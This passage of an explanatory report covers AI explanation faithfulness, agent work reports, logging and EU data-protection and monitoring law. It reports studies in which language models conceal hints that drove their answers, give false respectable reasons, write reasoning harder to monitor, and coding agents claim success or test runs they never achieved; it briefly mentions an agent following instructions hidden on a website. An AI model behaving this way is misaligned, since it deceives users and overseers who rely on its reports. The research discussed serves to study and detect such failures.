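In such a test, reported on the blog Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who get through 50 requests in a session may also be those who approve quickly from the start. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers who saw only a short description refused a larger share of unsafe requests, 45%, perhaps because half of their requests were unsafe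 and they soon learned to expect them.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through individual commands. But users may also reject a plan because they want something different, which is less likely with a routine command. Asking users to approve a plan is probably still better than asking them to approve each command, because there is only one plan, it comes before the work, and users can compare it with what they wanted.

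Anthropic responded by letting a classifier judge most commands by default. Anthropic sells the agent and gains when people can leave it running for longer, so independent tests of the classifier would be valuable. But the reasoning is sound. If each approval request takes effort to check and nearly all are harmless, people will stop checking, even if every request comes with a better explanation. Asking only about actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo would give people more reason to read each request.

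### When an explanation can be checked

For an employee reviewing a case like Marta's, an explanation is worth checking only if most of the following are true:

- It refers to something he can look at without relying on the AI, such as the move-in date on her application form.
- A mistake would be visible there. If the form repeated the agency's wrong date, comparing the two would only reassure him.
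- The check is much quicker than assessing the whole application himself.
- He knows enough to recognise a mistake, for instance that a move between two flats in the same building should not count as a new address.
- He has the time to look, the authority to change the result, and something to gain from being right.
- He sometimes learns whether his decisions were correct.

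## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can contain only true facts and still leave out the real reason for a decision. Suppose the employee at Marta's bank checks the reasons on his screen against her application form and finds them all correct. She did move last year and miss a payment. If the software actually marked her down for her postcode, he won't be able to find that out from the form.

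An explanation is faithful to the degree that it states what produced the output, whether or not the decision was right. For example, the credit agency explains a wrong decision faithfully when it reports that it gave Marta only 3 points because it had her address history wrong. Readers have little reason to question an unfaithful explanation when the decision is right.

### How an explanation can be plausible and false

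Methods such as SHAP, which assign each feature of a case a share of the result, can mislead even when they work as designed. Suppose the agency replaces its points system with a model that gives applicants like Marta 45 points and deducts 12 only if they have both moved recently and missed a payment. Marta scores 33. Compared with an applicant who has done neither, SHAP splits the 12 points equally, so her explanation reads "recent move −6, missed payment −6". Correcting her address history would remove the whole deduction and bring her to 45, the bank's cut-off, so she would get the loan. But from the explanation she would naturally conclude that the correction would bring her only to 39, which is too low.

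A language model's written reasons are even more loosely connected to its answer, because they are further generated text and need not describe the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a bank has a language model read application files, and Marta's file contains an old note in which an employee wrote "probably refuse". The model might recommend refusal because of the note but cite unstable finances, as refusal letters often do.

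### Testing with planted hints

Researchers test for this by planting such an influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the answer changes to D, count the hint as having influenced the model. Ignore all other cases.
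4. Check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.
5. Divide the number of acknowledged hints by the number that influenced the answer.

If hints changed 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledged 10 of them, the faithfulness rate would be 25%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. As Young recounts, they showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert shifted models' answers, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned the cues. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.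 *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which reasoning models used a hint but produced text denying they had seen one.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. A language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged each hint. Young also used a second method that searched for telltale phrases, then sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

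| What the hint said | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All written hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

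The methods' results differ most for the hint that gives an expert's opinion, probably because the phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believed. The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that writes "the professor says D, but let me work it out" and then answers D has mentioned the hint without acknowledging that it relied on it.

Rates also ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and they differed between studies of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's single judge, almost twice the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that the difference may come from his more explicit hints, his broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model. Customers would therefore learn very little from a developer's claim that a model is "75% faithful" unless the developer also described the test.

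Some changed answers may have nothing to do with the hint, since a model can switch to the suggested option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, which make a lucky match less likely, and by counting only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also plants hints towards right answers in medical questions, which makes it possible to look for unstated reasons behind correct advice.

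*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to the whole approach, stating in its subtitle that written reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization". Every explanation leaves something out, and a model might omit the hint but report its other steps truthfully. Still, Marta most needs to know the factor that changed the result. Passing the test also has limited value, because it shows only that a model acknowledges the kinds of influence researchers thought to plant, and nobody has a list of the influences on a real loan decision.

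### Asking the model directly

People who receive a decision usually see the model's final answer but not the reasoning before it. Young counted keywords in both and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young infers that models suppress what they have recognised, but some may have given no reasons at all because the prompt only asked them to select an answer.

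Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, avoided this ambiguity by asking models for their reasons. They had three models list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included Einstein more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted into the model's reasoning an instruction to avoid Einstein, either out of hatred for humans or because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The model usually left him out, and the researchers asked it why.

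The models disclosed the real reason in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases when it was hateful, and in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% when it was milder. Otherwise they often gave false but respectable reasons, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. They were much more likely to disclose a presentable reason, which is a bad property in a system that has to explain refusals.

Some of these rates may be too low. In one place the paper describes the follow-up question as coming only after a changed answer, and in another as coming after all 30,000 answers. DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item in 43.6% of the cases with a mild reason, so in those cases there was no change to admit. If the 35.3% includes them, its rate among changed answers could be as high as 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for the hateful reason only from 5.1% to about 7%.

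The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that auditors must use other methods besides reading it.

### Persuasive reasons for false claims

Someone can also use an AI to argue for a claim that they know is false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 true or false news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI told them whether the headline was true, and they could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. The AI also gave 300 of the participants reasons for each verdict, while the other 289 saw only the verdict.

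Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding reasons raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the paper reports that wrong verdicts lowered belief by 1.72 points and adding reasons lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were 0.35 points less convincing for false headlines, with no significant difference for true ones.

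Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, because ratings moved 0.29 to 0.40 points further after the deceptive ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference has a simpler explanation. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. If participants' first ratings tended to be on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations had more room to move them, even if the arguments were no better.

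An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included trivia as well as headlines. One of its examples treats as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the example is backwards. The published version reports results only for headlines.

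The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment also read persuasive reasons for wrong answers, but GPT-4o was explaining its own mistaken advice, and nobody had told it to defend a wrong drug. The two situations can look the same to a reader, but they need different remedies. A better model would make fewer mistakes and so give the students fewer wrong explanations, but it would also write a better excuse for a landlord who has decided to reject tenants on benefits and wants an AI to blame their paperwork.

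In the headline experiment, the researchers chose each verdict and had GPT-3 argue for it by completing a sentence that began "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…". Even the "honest" explanations therefore did not show how an AI reached its verdict.

### What an agent did, and why

An agent's report on its work mixes claims that are easy to check with claims that are not. Suppose a booking agent writes, "I booked a table for 8 p.m. because nothing earlier was free." The restaurant's confirmation shows whether the booking exists, and a log of the agent's inputs and actions shows whether it looked for earlier tables. If the log shows that the agent found a free table at 7 p.m. and booked 8 p.m. anyway, the stated reason is false, but the log may not reveal the real one. The agent might have followed an instruction hidden on the restaurant's website or misread the time.

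The best evidence so far on how often reports and records disagree comes from coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the preceding conversations and tool records, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one session, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its work to the wrong place, so the user never got the requested change. The genuine test results made the mistaken report more believable.

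The researchers also classified 339 unfaithful claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved, and only 7.4% gave an unsupported cause. The second figure may be too low, because a user quickly notices that a program still crashes but may never discover that the agent blamed the wrong component. The claims about causes also concerned software faults, so they do not show how truthfully agents explain their own choices. The hint experiments are closer evidence on that question.

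Agents' reports also leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that an agent's final message referred to an average of 9.4% of its actions. Most of this omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent did. The measure is coarse because it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing files. Still, the finding suggests that users should be most careful with a summary when the work did not go as planned.

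In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, an agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run a test. They suggest that software could mark any claimed outcome for which the log contains no check. This would have caught the missing test run, but it would not catch a test that was run but checked the wrong thing. *AgentSWE* (2026) warns that even a log entry marked as completed does not prove that the intended result came about.

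Automatic checking is promising, but its accuracy depends on the checker. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model compare claims with logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 claims that the human coder rejected and rejected only seven that the coder accepted, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its overall error rate. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of the unfaithful claims they had identified, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Both studies used the same collection of programming sessions, so their results may not apply to agents that book restaurant tables or reply to tenants.

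Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. Users also complain about false claims of success. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 cases in which users described an agent misstating its own actions. In one case, the user found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files. People tend to write about agents when something goes wrong, so these complaints cannot show how common the problem is.

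### Explanations that somebody can test

If a letter explaining Marta's score wrongly says she has lived at her address for one year, she can correct the mistake, even if a language model wrote the letter without any information about how the agency calculated the score. If her score doesn't change after the correction, she also learns that the letter gave her the wrong reason.

A counterfactual explanation, such as "With five years at your address, you would have scored 45", is better still, because it is true or false regardless of who wrote it. The agency can check it by changing only that entry and running the model again. In the example with the 12-point deduction, the counterfactual would have told Marta what she needed to know, while the two 6-point deductions misled her. The hint test works the same way, by changing one thing and recording whether the answer changes.

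But the agency chooses which counterfactual to mention, and it could leave out that a different postcode would also have raised Marta's score to 45. An auditor could discover this by changing the postcode, but only if they thought to try it. Marta cannot run the test unless the agency gives her access to the model.

Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers for the same file. Suppose an auditor runs Marta's file 100 times with the employee's note and gets 60 refusals, then 100 times without it and gets 20. The note has clearly made refusal more likely, but the auditor can't be certain it decided her case. Agents are harder to rerun because their surroundings change. By the time anyone investigates the restaurant booking, the 7 p.m. table may be gone, so the investigator would need a copy of what the agent saw.

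### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find a model's real reasons in its internal computations instead of its text. Hao and colleagues found that patterns of internal activity that researchers associate with flattery and deception were strongly active when the models invented reasons for leaving out Einstein. Young also cites research suggesting that a model's internal activity can contain information, missing from its written reasoning, about whether its answer is correct. Such methods might therefore flag an explanation as doubtful even when the text looks convincing.

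A flag might show that the model's activity resembled deception, but it would not show that Marta was refused because the postcode had lowered her score. Researchers could also have mislabelled the pattern, which might respond to something other than deception, such as an awkward question. Hao and colleagues studied lists of scientists and companies, so their results do not show how well the method would work on loan decisions.

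These methods also require the model's internal data, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The developer could run the analysis or let an independent auditor do it, but Marta would have to rely on their account. For now, interpretability can help auditors decide which explanations to investigate. They could then test a suspected factor by changing it and running the model again.

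The agency can avoid much of this difficulty in a decision like Marta's by keeping its original points system, although that system may predict missed payments less accurately than a complex model.

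## Logging, monitoring and data protection

An investigator can test an explanation only if somebody recorded what the system did. If Marta's credit agency had discarded its inputs right after calculating her score, nobody could show that it had given her 3 points for her address. But a log of a system's inputs, outputs and actions also contains personal data about everyone the system dealt with, and logs that are more useful for explaining decisions usually contain more of it.

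Monitoring can mean recording what a system did, watching its users for signs of harm, or watching the people who supervise the system or work under it. These activities collect different data about different people, and EU law treats them very differently.

### Records of what a system did

The AI Act divides record-keeping between the provider of a high-risk system and its deployer. The table gives the dates for a tool that screens job applicants. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists employment among the uses covered from December 2027.

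| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if there is a risk | 2 December 2027 |
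| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it is sold | 2 August 2026, on its face |

As with Article 86, the right to an explanation, it is unclear whether Article 72 has any effect on hiring tools before December 2027. The omnibus did not postpone it, but no hiring tool counts as high-risk until then. The monitoring is also meant to check that a system still meets requirements that are not yet in force. Under the amended text from the European Parliament and Council of the EU, the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan, so few providers are likely to have a finished plan before then. Article 111(2) also exempts older systems, so if an employer bought its hiring tool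 in 2026 and the tool's design stays much the same, the employer might have no duty under the AI Act to keep logs.

Article 12 is also of limited use to applicants because explaining a decision to the person it affected is not one of the purposes its logs must serve. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring under Article 72, and to the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. For a hiring tool, the provider decides which events are relevant, so it could record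 every crash and software update but omit the facts that would explain why an applicant got a low score.

Six months may also be too short. An applicant might learn after eight months that the same tool has rejected many people like her, but by then the employer could have lawfully deleted her log.

### What the GDPR allows

The AI Act does not override the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2(7) still applies data protection law to personal data processed under the Act, with specific exceptions that include bias detection. Four of the GDPR's rules matter most for logs:

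- Purpose limitation: a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. An employer that keeps logs to find faults in its hiring tool cannot simply start using them to rank its recruiters.
- Data minimisation: it may collect only what those purposes require.
- Storage limitation: it may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as those purposes require. The GDPR sets no number of months.
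- Access: people can ask for a copy of their data, including what a log contains about them, though the copy must not harm the rights of others.

A company also needs a legal ground for keeping a log. From December 2027 an employer can rely on its duty under Article 26(6). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has accepted similar reasoning under the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the duty of online platforms to protect minors can justify processing personal data if the company demonstrates that this is necessary and proportionate. But a legal duty to keep records does not justify recording everything. The same guidelines tell platforms that receive reports of illegal content not to demand the reporter's name unless they need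 it.

Until December 2027, most employers will have to rely on "legitimate interests", a ground that requires them to weigh their own reasons against the individual's rights. The EDPB adopted final guidelines on it on 10 November 2026. Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026) explains that the interest must be real and current, that the processing must be strictly necessary and not merely useful, and that the company must complete its assessment before processing starts. An employer could probably justify keeping scores and criteria in case a rejected applicant sues, but would struggle to justify keeping every web page its agent opened just because someone might want them later.

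The postponement of the AI Act spared employers a duty to keep logs, but it also removed the clearest legal ground for keeping them. If an applicant asks an employer to delete a log in 2026, the employer has to show that it needs the log, for instance to defend itself against a claim. In 2028, it can answer that the law obliges it to keep the log for six months.

### Guidance that has not arrived

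Official guidance on combining the two laws is late. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions) said the EDPB and the European Commission would issue joint guidelines later that year. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, reported in June that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. No draft seems to have appeared by early December.

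Officials' statements so far are fairly general. Roccia quotes Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, who said that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help a company meet the GDPR's accountability requirements. Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, objected that transparency has different purposes in the two laws, since in the GDPR it is meant to let people exercise their rights. His objection also applies to logs, because a record that lets an engineer find a fault may be useless to a job applicant who wants to know why she was rejected.

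In *EU AI Act*, Fazlioglu (2026) lists traceability and human oversight among the areas where the laws overlap, and warns of tension and inconsistency between them. Companies designing their logs now have to resolve such conflicts themselves and document their reasons.

### The log of a job application

Suppose Nora applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor, and the employer uses an AI agent to screen applicants. The advertisement asks for five years' experience. The agent reads her CV, emails her referee, opens web pages about her former employer, scores her and ranks her against 60 other applicants. It recommends rejection, and a recruiter confirms this after nine seconds. Nora has five years' experience, but the agent counted only three because it ignored two years of part-time work.

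| Log entry | Needed to explain the result? | Whom else it exposes | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, version of the agent, hiring criteria | Yes | Nobody | Keep it |
| Nora's name, address and phone number | No | People who live with her | Replace them with a code and store the key elsewhere |
| CV text that the agent read | Yes, mainly the employment dates | Former managers named in it | Restrict access, later delete all but the dates |
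| Emails with her referee | Only if they changed the score | The referee | Restrict access, black out the name in copies |
| Content of web pages | Rarely | Anyone named or pictured on them | Delete it early, keep the address and time of the visit |
| The agent's written reasoning | Sometimes | Anyone it speculates about | Restrict access |
| Score for each criterion, recommendation | Yes | Nobody | Keep them under the code |
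| Scores of the other applicants | Only to explain her rank | The 60 others | Replace names with codes, tell Nora only her own rank |
| Recruiter's name, decision and time spent | To show whether a human really reviewed it | The recruiter | Replace the name with a code, restrict access |

The criteria, the employment dates and the score for experience are enough to find the mistake. They would fit on a few lines, and they reveal nothing about anyone but Nora. An employer that recorded them could give her a better explanation than one that stored everything the agent saw but not how it counted her experience.

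However, it is hard to predict which entries will matter. If the agent had confused Nora with someone of the same name on a web page, the best evidence would be the page's content, and its address would be of little help once the page had changed. A sensible compromise is to keep such content for a few weeks, so that Nora has time to ask questions, and then delete it unless she has disputed the result.

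The agent's written reasoning is the hardest log entry to handle. Suppose it contains the sentence "Gap in 2023, possibly illness." This is a possibly false guess about Nora's health, and the GDPR protects health data more strictly than ordinary data. Data minimisation would suggest deleting the sentence. But it is also the best sign that the agent may have discriminated against her, even though a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. Deleting it would therefore protect the employer as well as Nora's privacy. Restricting access is better, because it keeps the sentence away from recruiters and preserves it for a court.

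Article 18 of the GDPR gives Nora a little-known right to make a company keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim. But she has to ask before the company deletes the log, so she has to know the log exists. A rejection letter that gave the deletion date would make this right far more useful.

### Why removing the name is not enough

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026, a log without names probably still falls under the GDPR. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) describes three tests. Data may count as anonymous if no record contains a combination of details unique to one person, if nobody could reasonably link a record to the same person in another dataset, and if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. A CV fails the first test, since probably only one applicant worked at the same three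 warehouses in the same years. Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but the employer then has to assess in more detail who could identify Nora.

Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) explains that coded data remains personal for the organisation with the key but may be anonymous for an independent recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The exception is a processor, a company that handles data on someone else's instructions, so if the employer can identify Nora, the log is also personal data for the firm that stores it for the employer.

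This could affect monitoring under Article 72 of the AI Act, for which the provider of a hiring tool needs data from its customers on how the tool performs. If the provider also hosts their logs, it is their processor for that service, and removing the names does not allow it to use the logs freely. If it receives only coded scores and error reports for its own monitoring, and cannot trace them to applicants, the data might be anonymous in its hands. The second arrangement exposes applicants less and would probably be enough to show that the tool often miscounts part-time work. But the guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and Mondaq describes the different treatment of processors as hard to follow.

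The log also contains data about other people, who are easy to forget. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* (2026) discusses a similar problem with search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must share search data with its competitors. A search for a name can contain personal data about both the person searching and the person named. The duty to anonymise covers the person searching, but details about the person named may remain personal data. Likewise, replacing Nora's name in the log with a code does not protect her referee, who was not an applicant and may have thought he was emailing a human recruiter.

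Logs also contain data about staff. In 2023 the CJEU ruled on the case of a man who had been both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank, Pankki S, and who wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn when and why they had looked. He could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the colleagues' rights had to be taken into account. On this reasoning, Nora has a fair case for learning that somebody confirmed her rejection on 4 March after nine seconds, but she probably won't learn who it was.

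### Watching users for distress and dependence

A hiring log mostly records facts the employer would need anyway. Rules on companion chatbots go further, because a company can comply only by analysing what its users say.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, differs from Washington's on when a notice is due. China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally took effect on 15 July 2026. The table uses the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published for comment in December 2025. The final wording may differ in detail, but the draft shows how much monitoring the regulator intended.

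| | California, SB 243 | China, draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must detect | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Extreme emotions, dependence on the service and risks to life, health or property |
| What it must do | Refer the user to a crisis service | Intervene and offer help; in an explicit suicide threat, have a human take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
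| Reminders | For known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, this is not a human | For everyone, a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use, and reminders when a user seems too dependent |
| Reports | From 1 July 2027, yearly figures on crisis referrals and a description of the company's protocols, without users' personal data | Safety assessments for the regulator, for instance once a service has a million registered users |

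California's duty requires less data. A message in which someone says they want to die is usually recognisable on its own or from the few messages around it, so the software can detect it during the conversation, show a crisis line number and add one to a counter. The company does not need to record the user's identity. SB 243 also forbids personal data in the yearly report, which removes one reason to keep it.

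Dependence on a chatbot shows over weeks rather than in any single message. To detect it, a company has to know how often a user comes back, at what hours, and perhaps whether she has stopped mentioning friends. A duty to detect dependence therefore requires companies, in practice, to build profiles of the people who have the most to lose if the data leaks. The Chinese draft would require companies to protect privacy while they assess users, and to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations. These safeguards limit what companies may do with the profiles but don't remove the need to build them.

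Detection will also produce many false alarms. Suppose a service has a million users in a given week, of whom 1,000 are at risk of suicide. If its software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 900 people who are at risk and 9,990 who are not. Only about 8% of the people it flags are at risk.

The harm from false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Showing a crisis line number to 9,990 people who do not need it causes mild annoyance, and it might save some of the 900. If each alarm instead led an employee to read the conversation and phone a relative, nearly 10,000 people would have a stranger read their private messages, and some relatives would learn things the user had told only a chatbot. The Chinese draft reserves human takeover for explicit statements about suicide, which should reduce false alarms considerably. But people who know that such statements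 may lead to a call to their family may stop making them, including those who would have accepted a crisis line number.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to look for suicidal users, so a company that does it voluntarily needs another justification. Remarks about suicidal thoughts reveal something about health, and the GDPR allows companies to process health data only on limited grounds. One is protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and chatbot users normally can consent. A company can instead ask for explicit consent when a user signs up, but those who refuse may include the people the check is meant to protect.

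### Telling people that software is reading their emotions

Article 50(3) of the AI Act seems to address this situation directly. According to the European Commission's summary, deployers must inform people exposed to an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system that it is operating. They must do so no later than the first exposure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It does not cover systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating criminal offences.

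The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which means data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking. The words someone types are not biometric data. Under Article 50(3), a company whose companion app detects sadness in a user's voice must therefore tell her, but it does not have to tell her if the app detects the same sadness in her messages, even though they may reveal far more. Typing rhythm would probably count as biometric data, so inferring her emotions from how she types could also require a notice.

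The GDPR fills part of the gap, since it requires companies to tell people what they use their data for. Companies usually do this in a privacy policy, which few users read, whereas the notice under Article 50 of the AI Act must be clear and distinguishable. But the notice required by Article 50(3) only has to cover the operation of the system. A user learns that software is analysing her voice but not that it has classified her as lonely, and she would have to request her data to find out.

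Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company may therefore analyse whether a customer calling its service centre sounds angry, if it tells her, but it may not do the same to the employee who takes the call. A system may detect that a lorry driver is tired, because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion.

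### Monitoring platform workers

The EU's most detailed limits on automated monitoring protect couriers, drivers and others who get their work through a digital platform. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, applies its rules on automated systems to self-employed people as well as employees. Article 7 forbids platforms to use such systems to:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state;
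- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union;
- infer sensitive facts such as ethnic origin, migration status, health or religion;
- identify a worker by comparing biometric data with a database of many people.

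A courier's platform is not allowed to try to detect her distress, whereas California requires companion chatbot companies to watch for it in their users. The rules differ because of the platform's power over the courier. If it knows she is desperate, it can offer her worse jobs, and she can hardly refuse to be monitored if she needs the income. Chatbot companies also stand to gain from lonely users, which is a good argument for limiting what they may do with the distress they detect.

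Article 9 of the directive requires the platform to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data and actions the systems monitor, and which main factors affect the decisions and how much they count. Workers must receive this in writing by their first working day. Their representatives get fuller information, which matters because a single courier rarely has the time or expertise to analyse a ranking system.

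Article 10 requires platforms to have people supervise these systems. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and involve the workers' representatives. It must have enough staff with the competence and authority to override the system, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. Only a human may suspend or close an account or end the working relationship.

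If a worker disputes a decision, Article 11 entitles her to an explanation from a human contact and, for serious decisions such as a suspension, to written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform must give a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. These rights also cover decisions that an automated system only supported, so a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the result, as Uber tried to do with the four deactivated drivers.

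EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The deadline alone did not give couriers new rights against their platforms, because a directive generally binds states, and one private party cannot enforce it directly against another. In a country that is late, couriers can rely on the GDPR and existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The European Commission can take late countries to the CJEU, but that helps couriers only after a delay.

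Countries also had different rules to begin with. Since 2021 all Spanish companies, not only platforms, have had to inform works councils about the parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. Elsewhere in the EU, an office worker whose employer uses the same kind of ranking as a delivery platform may have far weaker rights. From December 2027 the AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work, but it has no equivalent of the two-week review.

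### What override rates reveal

The directive requires reviewers to have real authority, and outsiders need a way to tell whether reviewers use it. An override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that human reviewers reject. If one reviewer at Marta's bank overrides 1% of recommended refusals, the bank can't tell much from that figure alone, but it can learn more by having a colleague re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score.

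Suppose the recheck finds that 5% of recommended refusals were wrong. Even if every one of the reviewer's overrides was justified, he caught at most one error in five. In general,

over-reliance ≥ 1 − r ÷ e,

where r is the override rate and e is the AI's error rate, as long as r is smaller than e. Here the result is 1 − 1 ÷ 5 = 80%. It is a minimum, since he may have overturned some correct refusals and caught even fewer errors.

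The recheck has to be fairly large. If the 5% came from 10 errors in a sample of 200, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 2.4% and 9%, which would put the minimum for over-reliance between about 59% and 89%. The bank could still be confident that he missed more than half of the errors. But if he had overridden 5% of the recommendations, the minimum would be zero, because he might have overturned all the wrong ones or an equal number of right ones.

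These figures describe how an employee does his job, so collecting them is also workplace surveillance. To interpret a low override rate, a bank will be tempted to record how long he spent on each file, which pages he opened and how far he scrolled. Knowing this, he may leave files open for longer without reading them. If his manager wants a rate of at least 3%, the employee can overturn a few refusals at random, which would harm the bank without helping the applicants who were wrongly refused. If the manager dislikes overrides because they take time, the employee will learn to avoid them. The AI Act does not protect employees from dismissal for overriding the system, as the directive does, so a bank employee would have to rely on general employment law.

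Figures for individuals are also less reliable than managers may think. If a careful reviewer would override 2% of recommendations, the chance that he overrides none in 100 cases is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so a record with no overrides proves little. For a team of ten such reviewers with 100 cases each, the chance of no overrides is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The bank can therefore detect routine approval sooner from the team's combined figures, without giving anyone a personal score.

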